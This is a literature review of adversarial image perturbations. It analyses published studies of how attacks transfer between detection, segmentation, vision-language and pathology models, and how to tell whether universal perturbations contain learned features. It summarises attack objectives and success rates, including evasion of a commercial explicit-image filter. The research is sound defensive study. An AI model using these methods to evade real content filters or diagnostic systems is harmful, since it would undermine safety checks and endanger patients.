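Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, ran an early test of image-specific transfer between tasks. Most detectors of the time classified hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, much as a segmentation network classifies pixels. The attack picks a wrong label for each pixel or box and looks for a perturbation r that minimises

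Loss(r) = Σ ( f_right(x + r, t) − f_wrong(x + r, t) ),

where f is the network's score for a label and the sum runs over every pixel or box t that the network still labels correctly. It stops when none are left, or after 150 to 200 steps.

The table gives scores on 687 photographs. The score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well they find each object with the right label and box, and the score for segmentation networks is the average overlap used in the GD-UAP experiments.

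| Perturbation made on | ZFNet detector | VGG-16 detector | AlexNet segmenter | VGG-16 segmenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 68.9% | 35.7% | 54.9% |
| ZFNet detector | 5.1% | 66.6% | 31.7% | 51.9% |
| VGG-16 detector | 55.0% | 7.2% | 34.5% | 43.1% |
| AlexNet segmenter | 55.6% | 68.6% | 4.0% | 54.1% |
| VGG-16 segmenter | 55.2% | 56.3% | 34.0% | 4.1% |

Perturbations made for one task on VGG-16 still lowered the score of a VGG-16 network doing the other task by about 12 points, in both directions. When the task stayed the same but the architecture changed, the drop was no more than 2.3 points. Among the pairs that differed in both, the largest drop was four points, from the ZFNet detector to the AlexNet segmenter, and these architectures are related because ZFNet is a modified AlexNet. Xie and colleagues concluded that perturbations are closely tied to the architecture.

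As a control, they shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations. The shuffled versions never lowered a network's score by more than about half a point, so strength alone does not explain the effect. But shuffling also changes the balance of fine and coarse detail, so the control does not show whether the original balance alone would have produced the effect.

The perturbations were also very faint, with a typical change of less than one brightness level out of 255, because the attack stops as soon as it fools the surrogate. Adding several perturbations together made the attack stronger. One detector used a ResNet-101, which none of the surrogates used. Its score fell from 80.2% to between 73.9% and 77.1% under single perturbations, and to 64.5% under the sum of all four, though this test had only 110 photographs.

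A year later, Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, found no cross-task effect. They altered photographs with three image-specific attacks on ImageNet classifiers, then passed them to the detectors Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object, and to a captioning network. The outputs looked the same as those for the unaltered photographs. They show example images without scores, so they could have missed a loss of a few points.

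Gurbaxani and Mishra argue that their perturbations failed on detectors because a detector crops each object before classifying it. Even on the surrogate, the perturbations stopped working after a rotation of one degree or the loss of two rows of pixels. This explanation is doubtful, because Faster R-CNN crops its internal feature maps and not the photograph, and RetinaNet does not crop at all. Resizing the photograph for the detector may have made them fail instead. The perturbations also transferred poorly between classifiers, so their failure on detectors probably has little to do with the change of task.

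### A striped pattern that crosses tasks

In *Regional Homogeneity*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) give the clearest case of a universal perturbation carrying over to a different task. They noticed that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks have larger areas of similar value than those computed on ordinary networks. They therefore built a small module that takes the gradient from an ordinary surrogate and makes it more even within chosen regions, by default the columns of the image.

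The module rescales each region separately, using two learned numbers per region, and has only 12 + 2K adjustable numbers for K regions. After training on 5,000 photographs, it is too simple to fit each one and gives almost the same output for all of them. Its failure to adapt produces the universality. Li and colleagues then feed it zeros instead of a gradient and take the sign of the output, which gives a fixed pattern at full strength:

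v = ε × sign( T(0) ),

where T is the module and ε the budget, by default 16/255.

The cross-task test changed both the task and the architecture. The fixed pattern was made on a segmentation network built on Xception-65, then added to photographs given to a Faster R-CNN detector built on VGG-16. The detector's mAP fell from 69.2 to 31.6. Three attacks that tailor a perturbation to each photograph, run on the same segmentation network, lowered it less, to 43.1, 41.6 and 36.2.

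Li and colleagues report no noise baseline for the detector, but another of their experiments partly substitutes for one. They randomly assigned +ε or −ε to each region of the image, which needs no network, and tested the resulting stripes on an adversarially trained classifier. The stripes raised its error rate by 14.0 points, compared with 24.6 for the full method. The same three image-specific attacks, computed on a trained Inception v3, raised it by only 6.9 to 10.8 points. If the detector is similarly sensitive to stripes, a good part of its drop in performance may have come from the striped design, regardless of what the segmentation network had learned.

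Li and colleagues' preliminary hypothesis is that their patterns attack the low-level part of a network. Their main evidence is the wrong labels that networks gave to the altered photographs. Photographs with a grid pattern, for example, were most often labelled "quilt", "shower curtain" or "container ship". They ran the cross-task test because networks for different tasks often have similar early layers. The result fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit if convolution made networks sensitive to stripes in general.

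### Flattening the feature map

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, designed an image-specific attack for crossing tasks. They compare it to lowering the contrast of a photograph until nobody can make out the objects. The attack picks one layer of an ImageNet classifier and alters the photograph so that the layer's outputs become as nearly equal as the budget allows. If the outputs are a₁ to aₙ and their average is ā, it minimises their standard deviation,

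Std(a) = √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) ).

This goal involves no labels. It is close to the opposite of GD-UAP's, which makes layers respond as strongly as possible.

A short derivation explains why flattening should do harm. Suppose that a later unit computes a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, y = w·a, which might be the score for the correct class. A small step of size α down the slope of the standard deviation changes each output by

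Δaᵢ = −α × (aᵢ − ā) / ( (n − 1) × Std(a) ).

Outputs above the average fall and those below it rise. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

Δy = −α × Cov(w, a) / Std(a).

The covariance is positive when the unit's larger weights fall on the larger outputs. This is usually why a unit responds strongly to a photograph, so flattening weakens the unit's response. Lu and colleagues use a different constant in front, which does not affect the sign.

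The argument shows that the correct class's score falls, but not that a wrong class's score overtakes it. Suppose a layer has the outputs 6, 0, 0 and 2, and a "cat" unit has the weights 1, −1, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 6. Halving every output's distance from the average changes the outputs to 4, 1, 1 and 2, and the score drops to 3. A "dog" unit with the opposite weights rises from −6 to −3, so "cat" still has the higher score. The argument is more convincing for detectors, which normally report an object only if its score passes a threshold. A low enough score therefore removes the object from the output, and Lu and colleagues do observe that objects tend to vanish.

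They tested the attack on five ready-made detectors at 16/255. In one experiment, they treated each detector's outputs on 5,000 clean ImageNet photographs as correct, so an unaffected detector would score 100. The table gives the scores for perturbations made on a VGG-16 classifier in 100 steps.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack on the label | 18.7 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
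| Same, with varied and shifted images | 16.3 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Dispersion reduction | 17.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The plain attack is designed only to make VGG-16 mislabel images, yet it cut Faster R-CNN's score to less than 3% of its original value. Cross-task transfer was already very strong, and dispersion reduction improves on it.

Lu and colleagues also used 1,000 photographs from each of two detection datasets, COCO and Pascal VOC, with three surrogates. Dispersion reduction lowered the five detectors' average mAP to 12.8 and two segmentation networks' average overlap to 20.0%. The paper reports 16.7 and 25.9% for the best rival attacks, but these averages mix runs of 20 steps with runs of 100. Averaging only the individual results at 100 steps gives the best rivals about 14.7 and 23%, so dispersion reduction still does better, but by a smaller margin.

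The attack also worked on four of Google's commercial image services, with 100 photographs for each test. Perturbations made on VGG-16 cut the accuracy of image labels to 23% and of the filter for explicit images to 35%, measured against the services' own answers on clean photographs. The service that reads text recognised only 4.1% of words correctly. Reading has little to do with ImageNet's classes, so this is some evidence that the attack transfers for a more basic reason than shared object categories. But 16/255 is a large budget for small lettering, and Lu and colleagues compare their attack only with other attacks, not with noise.

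The size of the perturbations probably also explains why these results differ so much from those of Xie and colleagues, who found a shared architecture almost necessary for transfer. At 16/255, sharing an architecture hardly mattered. Three of the detectors are built on ResNet-50, and on COCO and Pascal VOC the plain attack left them with an average mAP of 8.1 when the surrogate was VGG-16 and 13.4 when it was ResNet-152, which is more similar to them. Faint perturbations seem to depend on details that only similar networks share, while strong ones disturb most networks. Some of that disturbance may come from damage to the photograph itself, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues caution about untargeted attacks at this budget.

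Lu and colleagues also expected shared low-level features to explain the transfer. But when they attacked the layers of VGG-16 one at a time, attacking the middle layers lowered detection and segmentation scores more than attacking the early ones. This is evidence against a purely low-level explanation, but it is not conclusive. The standard deviation also fell most in the middle layers, which Lu and colleagues explain by the budget limiting how far an early layer can be flattened. Early features could therefore be just as widely shared but harder to suppress.

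The middle layer they chose is the seventh of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers. Its features need not represent objects, because each output depends on a patch of only 40 by 40 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, which is large enough for fur or an eye but seldom for a whole animal.

### Shared backbones

Developers usually build a detector or segmentation network by taking a network already trained to classify ImageNet, replacing its last layers with new ones that find boxes or label pixels, and continuing training. The reused part, called the backbone, can therefore keep features it learned for classification. In FCN-8s, for example, the backbone is a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, as Metzen and colleagues explain.

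Suppose a segmentation network and a detector both start from the same VGG-16 ImageNet weights. If further training changes those weights only slightly, a perturbation that works through the original weights will affect both networks, whatever their tasks. This may be what happens with the VGG-16 pair of Xie and colleagues. Their segmenter uses the FCN design, which, like Faster R-CNN, normally starts from ImageNet weights, so the loss of 12 points could come from inherited weights as easily as from a common architecture.

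The same doubt applies to the results within detection. Two ZFNet detectors trained on separate sets of photographs were very vulnerable to each other's perturbations. One detector's score fell from 56.0% to 25.4%, and the other's from 58.7% to 30.4%. The two sets did not overlap, so shared detection photographs cannot be the reason. But if both detectors started from the same ImageNet classifier, they shared most of their early training.

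In the extreme case, A and B are zero. Many recent systems leave a large pretrained backbone unchanged and add only a small part for each task. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) attacks such backbones without using labels. Its image-specific perturbation shifts the backbone's attention, which determines how much each part of the image influences the others, and moves the backbone's final description of the image away from the original. At only 2/255, it misled three vision transformers on 97.4% to 98.4% of photographs in ordinary classification. Silva and colleagues point out that one attack is enough for every task that uses the same backbone.

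This matters for security, but it is hardly transfer between networks, because the surrogate and target are the same network up to the last few layers. The shared layers also explain why Silva and colleagues could get their best results by attacking attention in the last layer. Features there are the most specialised, but an attacker who has the target's backbone does not need features that other networks share.

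Inherited weights cannot explain transfer between different architectures, since the weights of an Xception-65 do not fit a VGG-16. The striped pattern of Li and colleagues and most of the dispersion results therefore need another explanation. Both networks may have learned from ImageNet separately and come to similar features that way. But common pretraining does not guarantee transfer, as GD-UAP's weak results on the retrained ImageNet networks of Huan and colleagues showed.

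Comparing detectors with and without ImageNet pretraining would separate these causes better. An experimenter could train two detectors with the same design on the same detection data, one starting from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights, and attack both with perturbations made using an ImageNet classifier. If the second detector resisted much better, pretraining would explain most of the transfer. Otherwise, the cause would have to be the architecture, the damage to the photographs or features that networks learn from almost any photographs. The studies by Xie, Li and Lu and their colleagues report no such comparison.

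### One model with several tasks

In newer vision-language models, all tasks can share even the last layers. Unified models such as Florence-2 use the same weights to describe a photograph, list its objects or locate one of them, depending on a written instruction. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for attacks on such models, with 3,000 photographs from COCO. Each contains an object that the attack should make the model mistake for something else, such as a cat for a dog. An attack fully succeeds only if the model gives the same false answer in four tasks: writing a caption, detecting objects, naming the object in a marked region and locating a named object.

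Their own attack, CRAFT, is image-specific and has a budget of 16/255. It changes F, the model's internal description of the region that contains the object, by minimising

Loss = max( 0, sim(F, n) − sim(F, p) + 0.9 ),

where sim measures similarity, p is the model's representation of the word for the false category, and n stands for those of the true category and all the others. The loss reaches zero once F resembles "dog" more than the alternatives by a margin of 0.9.

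The next table compares CRAFT with attacks that Zhao and colleagues optimised for one task at a time. It shows how often Florence-2 gave the chosen false answer.

| Attack optimised for | Caption | Detection | Region | Location | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 93.5% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 21.3% |
| Detection | 45.1% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 51.8% | 31.6% |
| Region | 52.3% | 54.8% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 42.0% |
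| Location | 24.4% | 25.7% | 27.7% | 73.6% | 15.3% |
| Internal description (CRAFT) | 76.5% | 56.5% | 84.9% | 64.9% | 47.1% |

Within a row, the weights and the altered photographs stay the same and only the task changes. The caption attack still lost between 63% and 74% of its success on another task. To cross tasks reliably, a targeted perturbation therefore has to change the part of the model's internal description that the other tasks use, even when the weights are identical.

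Zhao and colleagues attribute the transfer between tasks to the unified representation space, which is a convincing explanation for a single model. Crude damage could make Florence-2 miss a cat, but would hardly ever make it report a dog in the same place in four different tasks. Replacements within a broad category, such as one animal for another, also tended to succeed more often than those between unlike things. However, the result concerns features shared between the tasks of one model, and gives little evidence about whether separately trained models share them.

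In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) improved on CRAFT with an attack that repeatedly combines the best of several candidate perturbations. At 32/255, it produced the false answer in all four tasks for 44.3% of photographs on Florence-2, compared with 35.5% for CRAFT in the same study. They attribute this to manipulating shared object-level semantics. Limiting the perturbation to the object supports this explanation, because it raised success in all four tasks from 38.5% to 44.3% despite leaving fewer pixels to change.

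It is unclear whether their attack also transfers between models. Lin and colleagues state that they made the altered photographs on Florence-2, so their results for two other unified models should measure transfer. But full success was higher on one of these, UnifiedIO-2 (51.0%), than on Florence-2 itself. That would be very unusual for transferred perturbations, so without more detail it would be unwise to count this result as evidence of shared semantics between models.

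### A universal pattern for pathology models

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) returns to a single fixed pattern. Its targets are seven large vision transformers trained on microscope images of tissue. Hospitals and researchers can use these models as backbones for many diagnostic tasks. The attack adjusts the pattern so that a model's descriptions of each image with and without it are as dissimilar as possible. This took 900 images and about 13 minutes. The budget was 20/255, twice the usual one for universal perturbations.

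A simple classifier on top of each model then sorted new images into nine types of tissue. A pattern made on UNI2-h reduced that model's accuracy to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine equally common types. It also lowered Virchow2's accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise within the same limit had a negligible effect on all seven models. The noise was somewhat weaker than the pattern because it was uniform, but a difference this large must come mainly from the pattern's structure.

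Every target model classified tissue, so the test was not fully cross-task. Wang and colleagues leave segmentation and cell counting to future work. They also applied the pattern to a separate dataset with six types of tumour, where accuracy fell by about 20%. Since the attack does not use labels, it might well disturb other tasks built on the same backbones, but that would again involve a shared backbone.

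Wang and colleagues conclude that independently trained models have converged on a similar way of representing tissue. But three of the seven models come from one developer and two from another, so they are less independent than this suggests. Wang and colleagues also describe a more mechanical cause. The pattern often shows a visible grid, which they trace to the patches into which a vision transformer divides an image. Their models typically use patches 14 pixels wide. A pattern that repeated exactly every 14 pixels would add the same disturbance to every patch in any model with that patch size, whatever the model had learned about tissue.

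Random masking during the search and a step that ignores part of the attention mechanism made the pattern weaker on UNI2-h but stronger on the other models. Wang and colleagues explain that these changes push the attack towards single patches and away from the relations between them. This is consistent with a local cause for the transfer, though the local features could be learned rather than effects of the shared patch grid. Shifting the finished pattern sideways by half a patch, or testing it on pathology models with 16-pixel patches, would show how much the transfer depends on that grid.

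## Tests of whether universal perturbations contain learned features

Shifting a pattern by half a patch tests whether its effect depends on a network's structure. Other experiments test for signs that a perturbation contains something the surrogate learned about its classes.

### The retraining test

The best-known of these experiments comes from Ilyas and colleagues, whose theory attributes transfer to non-robust features. Building loosely on earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, they treat a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it averages zero over the data. In a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if

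E[ y × f(x) ] > 0,

which means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A robust feature stays useful even when an attacker changes every image in the worst way the budget allows. Suppose y × f(x) averages 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image. The average falls to −0.2, so the feature now points to the wrong class. It is useful but non-robust.

To check whether perturbations contain learned features, the experimenter takes a photograph of a dog, picks a class at random, say "cat", and perturbs the photograph until a trained network labels it "cat". The experimenter then adds the photograph to a new training set with the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog. After every photograph has been changed and relabelled this way, only the perturbations predict the labels. The experimenter trains a new network on this set and tests it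 on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the network does better than chance, the perturbations must have contained patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs.

On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the new network reached 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. On a reduced version of ImageNet it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a harder version in which the wrong class follows a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. A network that relies on the visible dog will then learn to call dogs cats and fail on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

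They also cite an experiment by Nakkiran, who deliberately made perturbations that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. This result is expected if transfer depends on features of the data. But a high score in the retraining test shows only that perturbations carry a signal. Their ability to fool a second network could still depend in large part on something else.

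### Universal perturbations in the test

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues applied the test to targeted universal perturbations. They made the perturbations on a ResNet-18, mostly using a dataset that groups 60 ImageNet classes into ten broad ones, such as bird, truck and fungus. A universal perturbation fails on some images, so they kept only the images on which it worked and reduced the comparison set to match.

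Two of the three budgets below limit the total length of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel. A length of 6, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about four brightness levels, but the attacker may concentrate the change in a few places. The last two columns give the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Chance accuracy is 10% throughout.

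| Data | Budget | Trained on image-specific perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet groups | Length 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten ImageNet groups | 8/255 per pixel | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Universal perturbations therefore contain a signal that generalises, but it is weak. Park and colleagues note that a ResNet-18 built on fixed random features scores above 30%, presumably when trained on correct labels.

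With accuracies this low, the small signal might come from robust features. A perturbation might make every image very slightly more bird-shaped, even if it cannot turn a dog into a bird, and a network could learn from that. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment at 8/255 with labels shifted by a fixed rule, so that the robust features matched the wrong class. Accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, still well above chance, so robust features explain at most part of the signal.

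In another check, they trained only a final linear layer on the relabelled images, using the internal features of networks already trained on ordinary photographs. Features from an ordinary ResNet-18 gave 36.9%, those from a ResNet-18 with different starting weights 35.0%, those from a VGG-16 26.4% and those from an adversarially trained network 22.3%. The two ordinary ResNet-18s gave similar results, which suggests that they had learned much the same features for the perturbations to use. The lower figure for VGG-16 could mean that architecture affects which features a network learns, but VGG-16's features may just suit a linear layer less well.

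### Why a perturbation can resemble its class and teach little

When their contrast is increased, the universal perturbations look far more meaningful than the image-specific ones. Those for "bird" contain recognisable birds' heads, and those for "car" contain outlines of cars. To find out whether these parts matter, Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from a perturbation and tested each patch alone. The patches that most often produced the target class also looked most like it, a property they call semantic locality. For the perturbations with a limit on length, they first scaled all the patches to equal strength, so the result does not simply reflect where the perturbation was strongest. However, they relied on their own judgement of what each patch looked like and did not measure the resemblance.

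The other property they tested was spatial invariance, which means that a universal perturbation still works after it is shifted. Park and colleagues sketch an argument that this property is almost inevitable, even though it sounds like a sign of object recognition. Let T shift an image sideways. A shifted photograph T(x) is still a natural photograph, so the network should give T(x) + v the target label when v is a universal perturbation. Shifting everything back gives x + T⁻¹(v). If shifting an image has little effect on the network's output, the network gives this image the same label, so the shifted perturbation T⁻¹(v) works on x too.

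The argument needs only a universal pattern and a network that tolerates shifts, which convolution encourages. Evenly spaced stripes would satisfy it as well as a v that looks like a bird, so spatial invariance is poor evidence of learned features. Semantic locality is better evidence, because a pattern would be unlikely to contain a bird's head if it did not depend on what the surrogate had learned about birds.

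Even so, the resemblance did not help the new networks classify birds. Park and colleagues examined the change by computing each perturbation on K images at once, for K = 1 (an ordinary image-specific perturbation) and larger values.

| Images per perturbation (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after retraining | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

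The signal had mostly gone by K = 32, while clear birds appeared only from about K = 64. Sharing one budget between two images does not by itself explain the lower accuracy for pairs, because image-specific perturbations with half the budget gave 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for pairs. Accuracy rose only to 23.9% when the images came from a single class, and to 27.1% when they came from a single breed of dog.

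A likely explanation is that image-specific perturbations contain a wider variety of cues than universal ones. Suppose 100 faint cues help to distinguish birds from other things. An image-specific perturbation can use whichever 40 are easiest to insert into that photograph, and across thousands of photographs all 100 become linked to the label "bird". A universal perturbation can use only the cues that work on any background, perhaps three of them, and has to make them strong. Those three may form a visible beak. A network trained on images with this perturbation only needs to detect the beak, which is of little use for recognising a real bird seen from behind.

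This fits the observations that separate universal perturbations for one class look alike and that using more of them in the training set raised accuracy only slightly. It also means the retraining test may underestimate what a universal perturbation contains, because the new network can easily memorise a fixed pattern without learning anything broader from it.

### Correlating the outputs

In a 2020 paper on the mutual influence of images and perturbations, Zhang and colleagues fed VGG-19 an image a, a perturbation b and their sum c, and recorded the thousand class scores for each. They measured the Pearson correlation of the scores for c with those for a, and with those for b. This correlation is 1 if two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The input with the stronger correlation has contributed more to the output.

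They first tried the method on pairs of photographs added together. In one pair, the sum's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the first photograph's scores and 0.19 with the second's, and VGG-19 labelled the sum "wood rabbit", the same label as the first photograph. Among 1,000 pairs, the sum took the label of one of its two photographs in 445 cases, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time.

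When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the network's scores for the sum correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the photograph. With an untargeted universal perturbation, the sum's scores also correlated more strongly with the perturbation's, though less clearly. With image-specific perturbations, the sum's scores correlated only weakly with the perturbation's and more strongly with the photograph's, even though the network mislabelled the sum. Zhang and colleagues concluded that universal perturbations are features in their own right, whereas image-specific ones form features only in combination with their image. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a short workshop paper, made the same argument.

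*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports that targeted universal perturbations sharply lowered the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the responses in a network's layers. The paper attributes the drop to dominant features in the perturbation.

"Feature" has a weak meaning here, as a linear network shows. The scores for the sum are then just the two lists added together. If the lists are uncorrelated and have spreads σ_a and σ_b, the correlation between the perturbation's scores and the sum's is

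σ_b / √( σ_a² + σ_b² ).

If the standard deviation of the perturbation's scores is three times that of the photograph's, the correlations are 0.95 for the perturbation and 0.32 for the photograph. The measure reflects which input produces the stronger response. A pattern that strongly activates random filters could dominate an untrained network in the same way without containing learned features.

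Universal perturbations are more like features than image-specific ones by the correlation measure, but less like features by the retraining test. These results don't conflict, because the correlation measures how strongly one network responds to a pattern, while retraining measures what another network can learn about real photographs from many such patterns. Only the retraining test provides evidence about the features of the data.

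### Dominant labels

If a universal perturbation controls the output, most photographs should receive the same wrong label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already noticed this in 2016. They drew an arrow from each class to the class that most of its images moved to. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to one label. Their method did not target any particular label, and they suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

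Zhang and colleagues tested that suggestion in their 2021 paper on data-free perturbations. Their perturbation for VGG-16 turned 90.1% of photographs into "brain coral". If that label dominated because its region was large, the region would have to fill more of the space than those of the other 999 labels together, and random noise should often produce "brain coral" too. But noise strong enough to change 42.7% of labels produced it only 0.1% of the time. The dominant label also changed when they computed the perturbation on photographs of a different single class.

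The network's scores for the perturbation alone give a better explanation, since they ranked the classes in almost the same order as the average scores for the perturbed photographs. In the first few layers, the network's response to a perturbed photograph still resembled its response to the original photograph, but in most later layers it resembled the response to the perturbation alone.

About 1,300 to 4,900 of the 50,000 test photographs kept their labels when the pattern was added, depending on the network. GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 were each attacked with their own pattern, and 2,749 photographs kept their labels on both, about six times as many as expected by chance. Resistant photographs tended to contain strong edges and repetitive detail. This makes sense if the label depends on whether the network responds more strongly to the photograph or the pattern, and if both networks respond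 strongly to such detail.

### Would a shared label mean a shared feature?

If separately trained networks all gave the label "brain coral", that might suggest they had learned the same feature. In their 2022 work on FG-UAP, Ye and colleagues listed the dominant label for nine networks, each attacked with its own pattern.

| Network | Dominant label | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Pillow | 35.2% |
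| GoogLeNet | Brain coral | 82.2% |
| VGG-16 | Brain coral | 93.3% |
| VGG-19 | Brain coral | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Bubble | 51.2% |
| ResNet-152 | Theatre curtain | 86.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | Spider web | 78.1% |
| DeiT-S | Strainer | 63.8% |
| DeiT-B | Umbrella | 79.3% |

A pattern that has to work on every photograph will tend towards classes whose textures can fill a whole image, such as coral, curtains, webs and strainers. The agreement among three networks is therefore less surprising than it would be if all thousand labels had an equal chance.

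The label also depends on the method. *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) searched for a pattern that produces the same scores whatever photograph it is added to. On VGG-16, the dominant label was "sock" with ImageNet photographs and "church" with COCO photographs. VGG-19 gave "common iguana" with both sets, and ResNet-152 gave "theater curtain" with both, as it did in the later work.

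The choice of label is probably so unstable because a perturbation can push most photographs to any of many labels. Targeted FG-UAP perturbations made VGG-16 label 93.7% of photographs "brain coral", but they also achieved between 72.7% and 83.7% for ten randomly chosen classes. A small change in the loss or the photographs can therefore lead the search to a different label.

Disagreement between two networks' dominant labels is also weak evidence that they lack common features. Both might detect the same wavy lines in their early layers, but one might associate them with coral and the other with curtains. A shared dominant label would show that both networks had learned to associate a kind of texture with that label, but not that this association was needed to fool them.

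A more informative experiment adds one perturbation, made for a label chosen in advance such as "bird", to many photographs and records the labels that a second network gives them. Architecture does not determine which output unit stands for "bird", so if the perturbation produces that label more often than an unrelated one does, the two networks must have learned something in common, though it may be only a texture. Suppose the perturbation changes the second network's label on 60% of photographs and produces "bird" on 15%, compared with 3% for an unrelated perturbation. Shared learning is needed to explain the difference of about 12 percentage points, but the other errors could come from shared learning, architecture or general disturbance.

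Few data of this kind exist for universal perturbations, and the clearest come from Park and colleagues. They took images that had fooled a ResNet-18 into giving the target label and showed them to a second ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. For all ten classes, universal perturbations produced the target label on the second network less often than image-specific ones did. They graph the rates without listing them, and interpret the difference as a sign that networks share the features behind universal perturbations less than those behind image-specific ones.

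They also gradually strengthened a "bird" pattern. A separately trained ordinary network increasingly predicted "bird", but the pattern had no effect on an adversarially trained one at any strength. A universal perturbation made on the adversarially trained network was five times as long, and it fooled the ordinary network even when scaled down. Ordinary networks thus seem to respond to both robust and non-robust features, while adversarially trained networks seem to respond only to robust ones.

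### Features that slightly robust networks share

This asymmetry suggests that a somewhat robust surrogate might find features that more networks share. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this idea in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, using targeted, image-specific perturbations. Their surrogates were all ResNet-50s, adversarially trained against perturbations of different lengths, from 0 (ordinary training) to 5.

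They measured transfer in two ways at 16/255. The first was the share of 1,000 images to which the target network gave the chosen wrong label. The second was the similarity of features in the layer just before the class scores. They altered a photograph until the surrogate's features for it resembled those for a quite different photograph, then measured the cosine between the target's features for the two, which would be 1 if their directions were identical. Each figure is an average over 9,900 pairs.

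| Target | Chosen label, ordinary surrogate | Chosen label, surrogate trained at 0.1 | Cosine, ordinary surrogate | Cosine, surrogate trained at 0.1 | Cosine, surrogate trained at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
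| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks need not share many features, and that transfer between them may depend on a few very vulnerable ones. A slightly robust network, however, seems to rely on features that overlap with those of every network they tested. Making the surrogate more robust eventually reduces this overlap, perhaps because it no longer uses non-robust features that ordinary targets use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had proposed that robust features are more universal, and found the same rise and fall in transfer as robustness increases.

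The cosines can be compared only within a row. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has a cosine of 0.53 with the ordinary surrogate, although almost no targeted perturbation from that surrogate succeeded. Two unrelated photographs may well have a cosine of about that size in CLIP, but Springer and colleagues don't report this baseline.

The differences within rows are good evidence that learning matters, because the surrogate's architecture never changed. They also weaken the usual inference that two models share representations if attacks transfer between them. Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 could make VGG-16 give a chosen wrong label 40% of the time without moving most of VGG-16's features very far. It is unclear whether the benefit of using a slightly robust surrogate extends to universal perturbations. In the *RobustBlack* comparison, a universal perturbation transferred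 worse from a robust surrogate, but that surrogate may have been much more robust than is best for transfer.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports another limit to the theory of shared features. It compared networks trained with different objectives, such as predicting labels, matching altered views of an image or filling in hidden parts. Non-robust features that were useful under one objective were not useful under the others, and perturbations transferred poorly between objectives. The objective should matter less if non-robust features depended on the data alone. The result does not support an explanation based on architecture either, because the networks differed mainly in how they were trained.

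### Perturbations made without data or training

Searches found no retraining test on data-free perturbations, model-free patterns or perturbations from untrained surrogates, though they may have missed one. The closest result is from 2021, when Zhang and colleagues applied their layer-by-layer comparison to GD-UAP and found that its pattern also dominates the response, but less so in the last few layers. Like the correlation of outputs, this comparison measures the pattern's strength, not its learned content.

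The ordinary retraining test would work on some data-free perturbations, such as the targeted universal ones that the proxy-image method already makes. Researchers could also use the test to examine the semantic content attributed to PSP-UAP if they adapted that method to target chosen classes.

This test would be pointless for an untrained surrogate, because its "cat" output has no connection with cats. A network trained on the resulting labels should score at chance on real photographs, whether or not the perturbations fool other networks.

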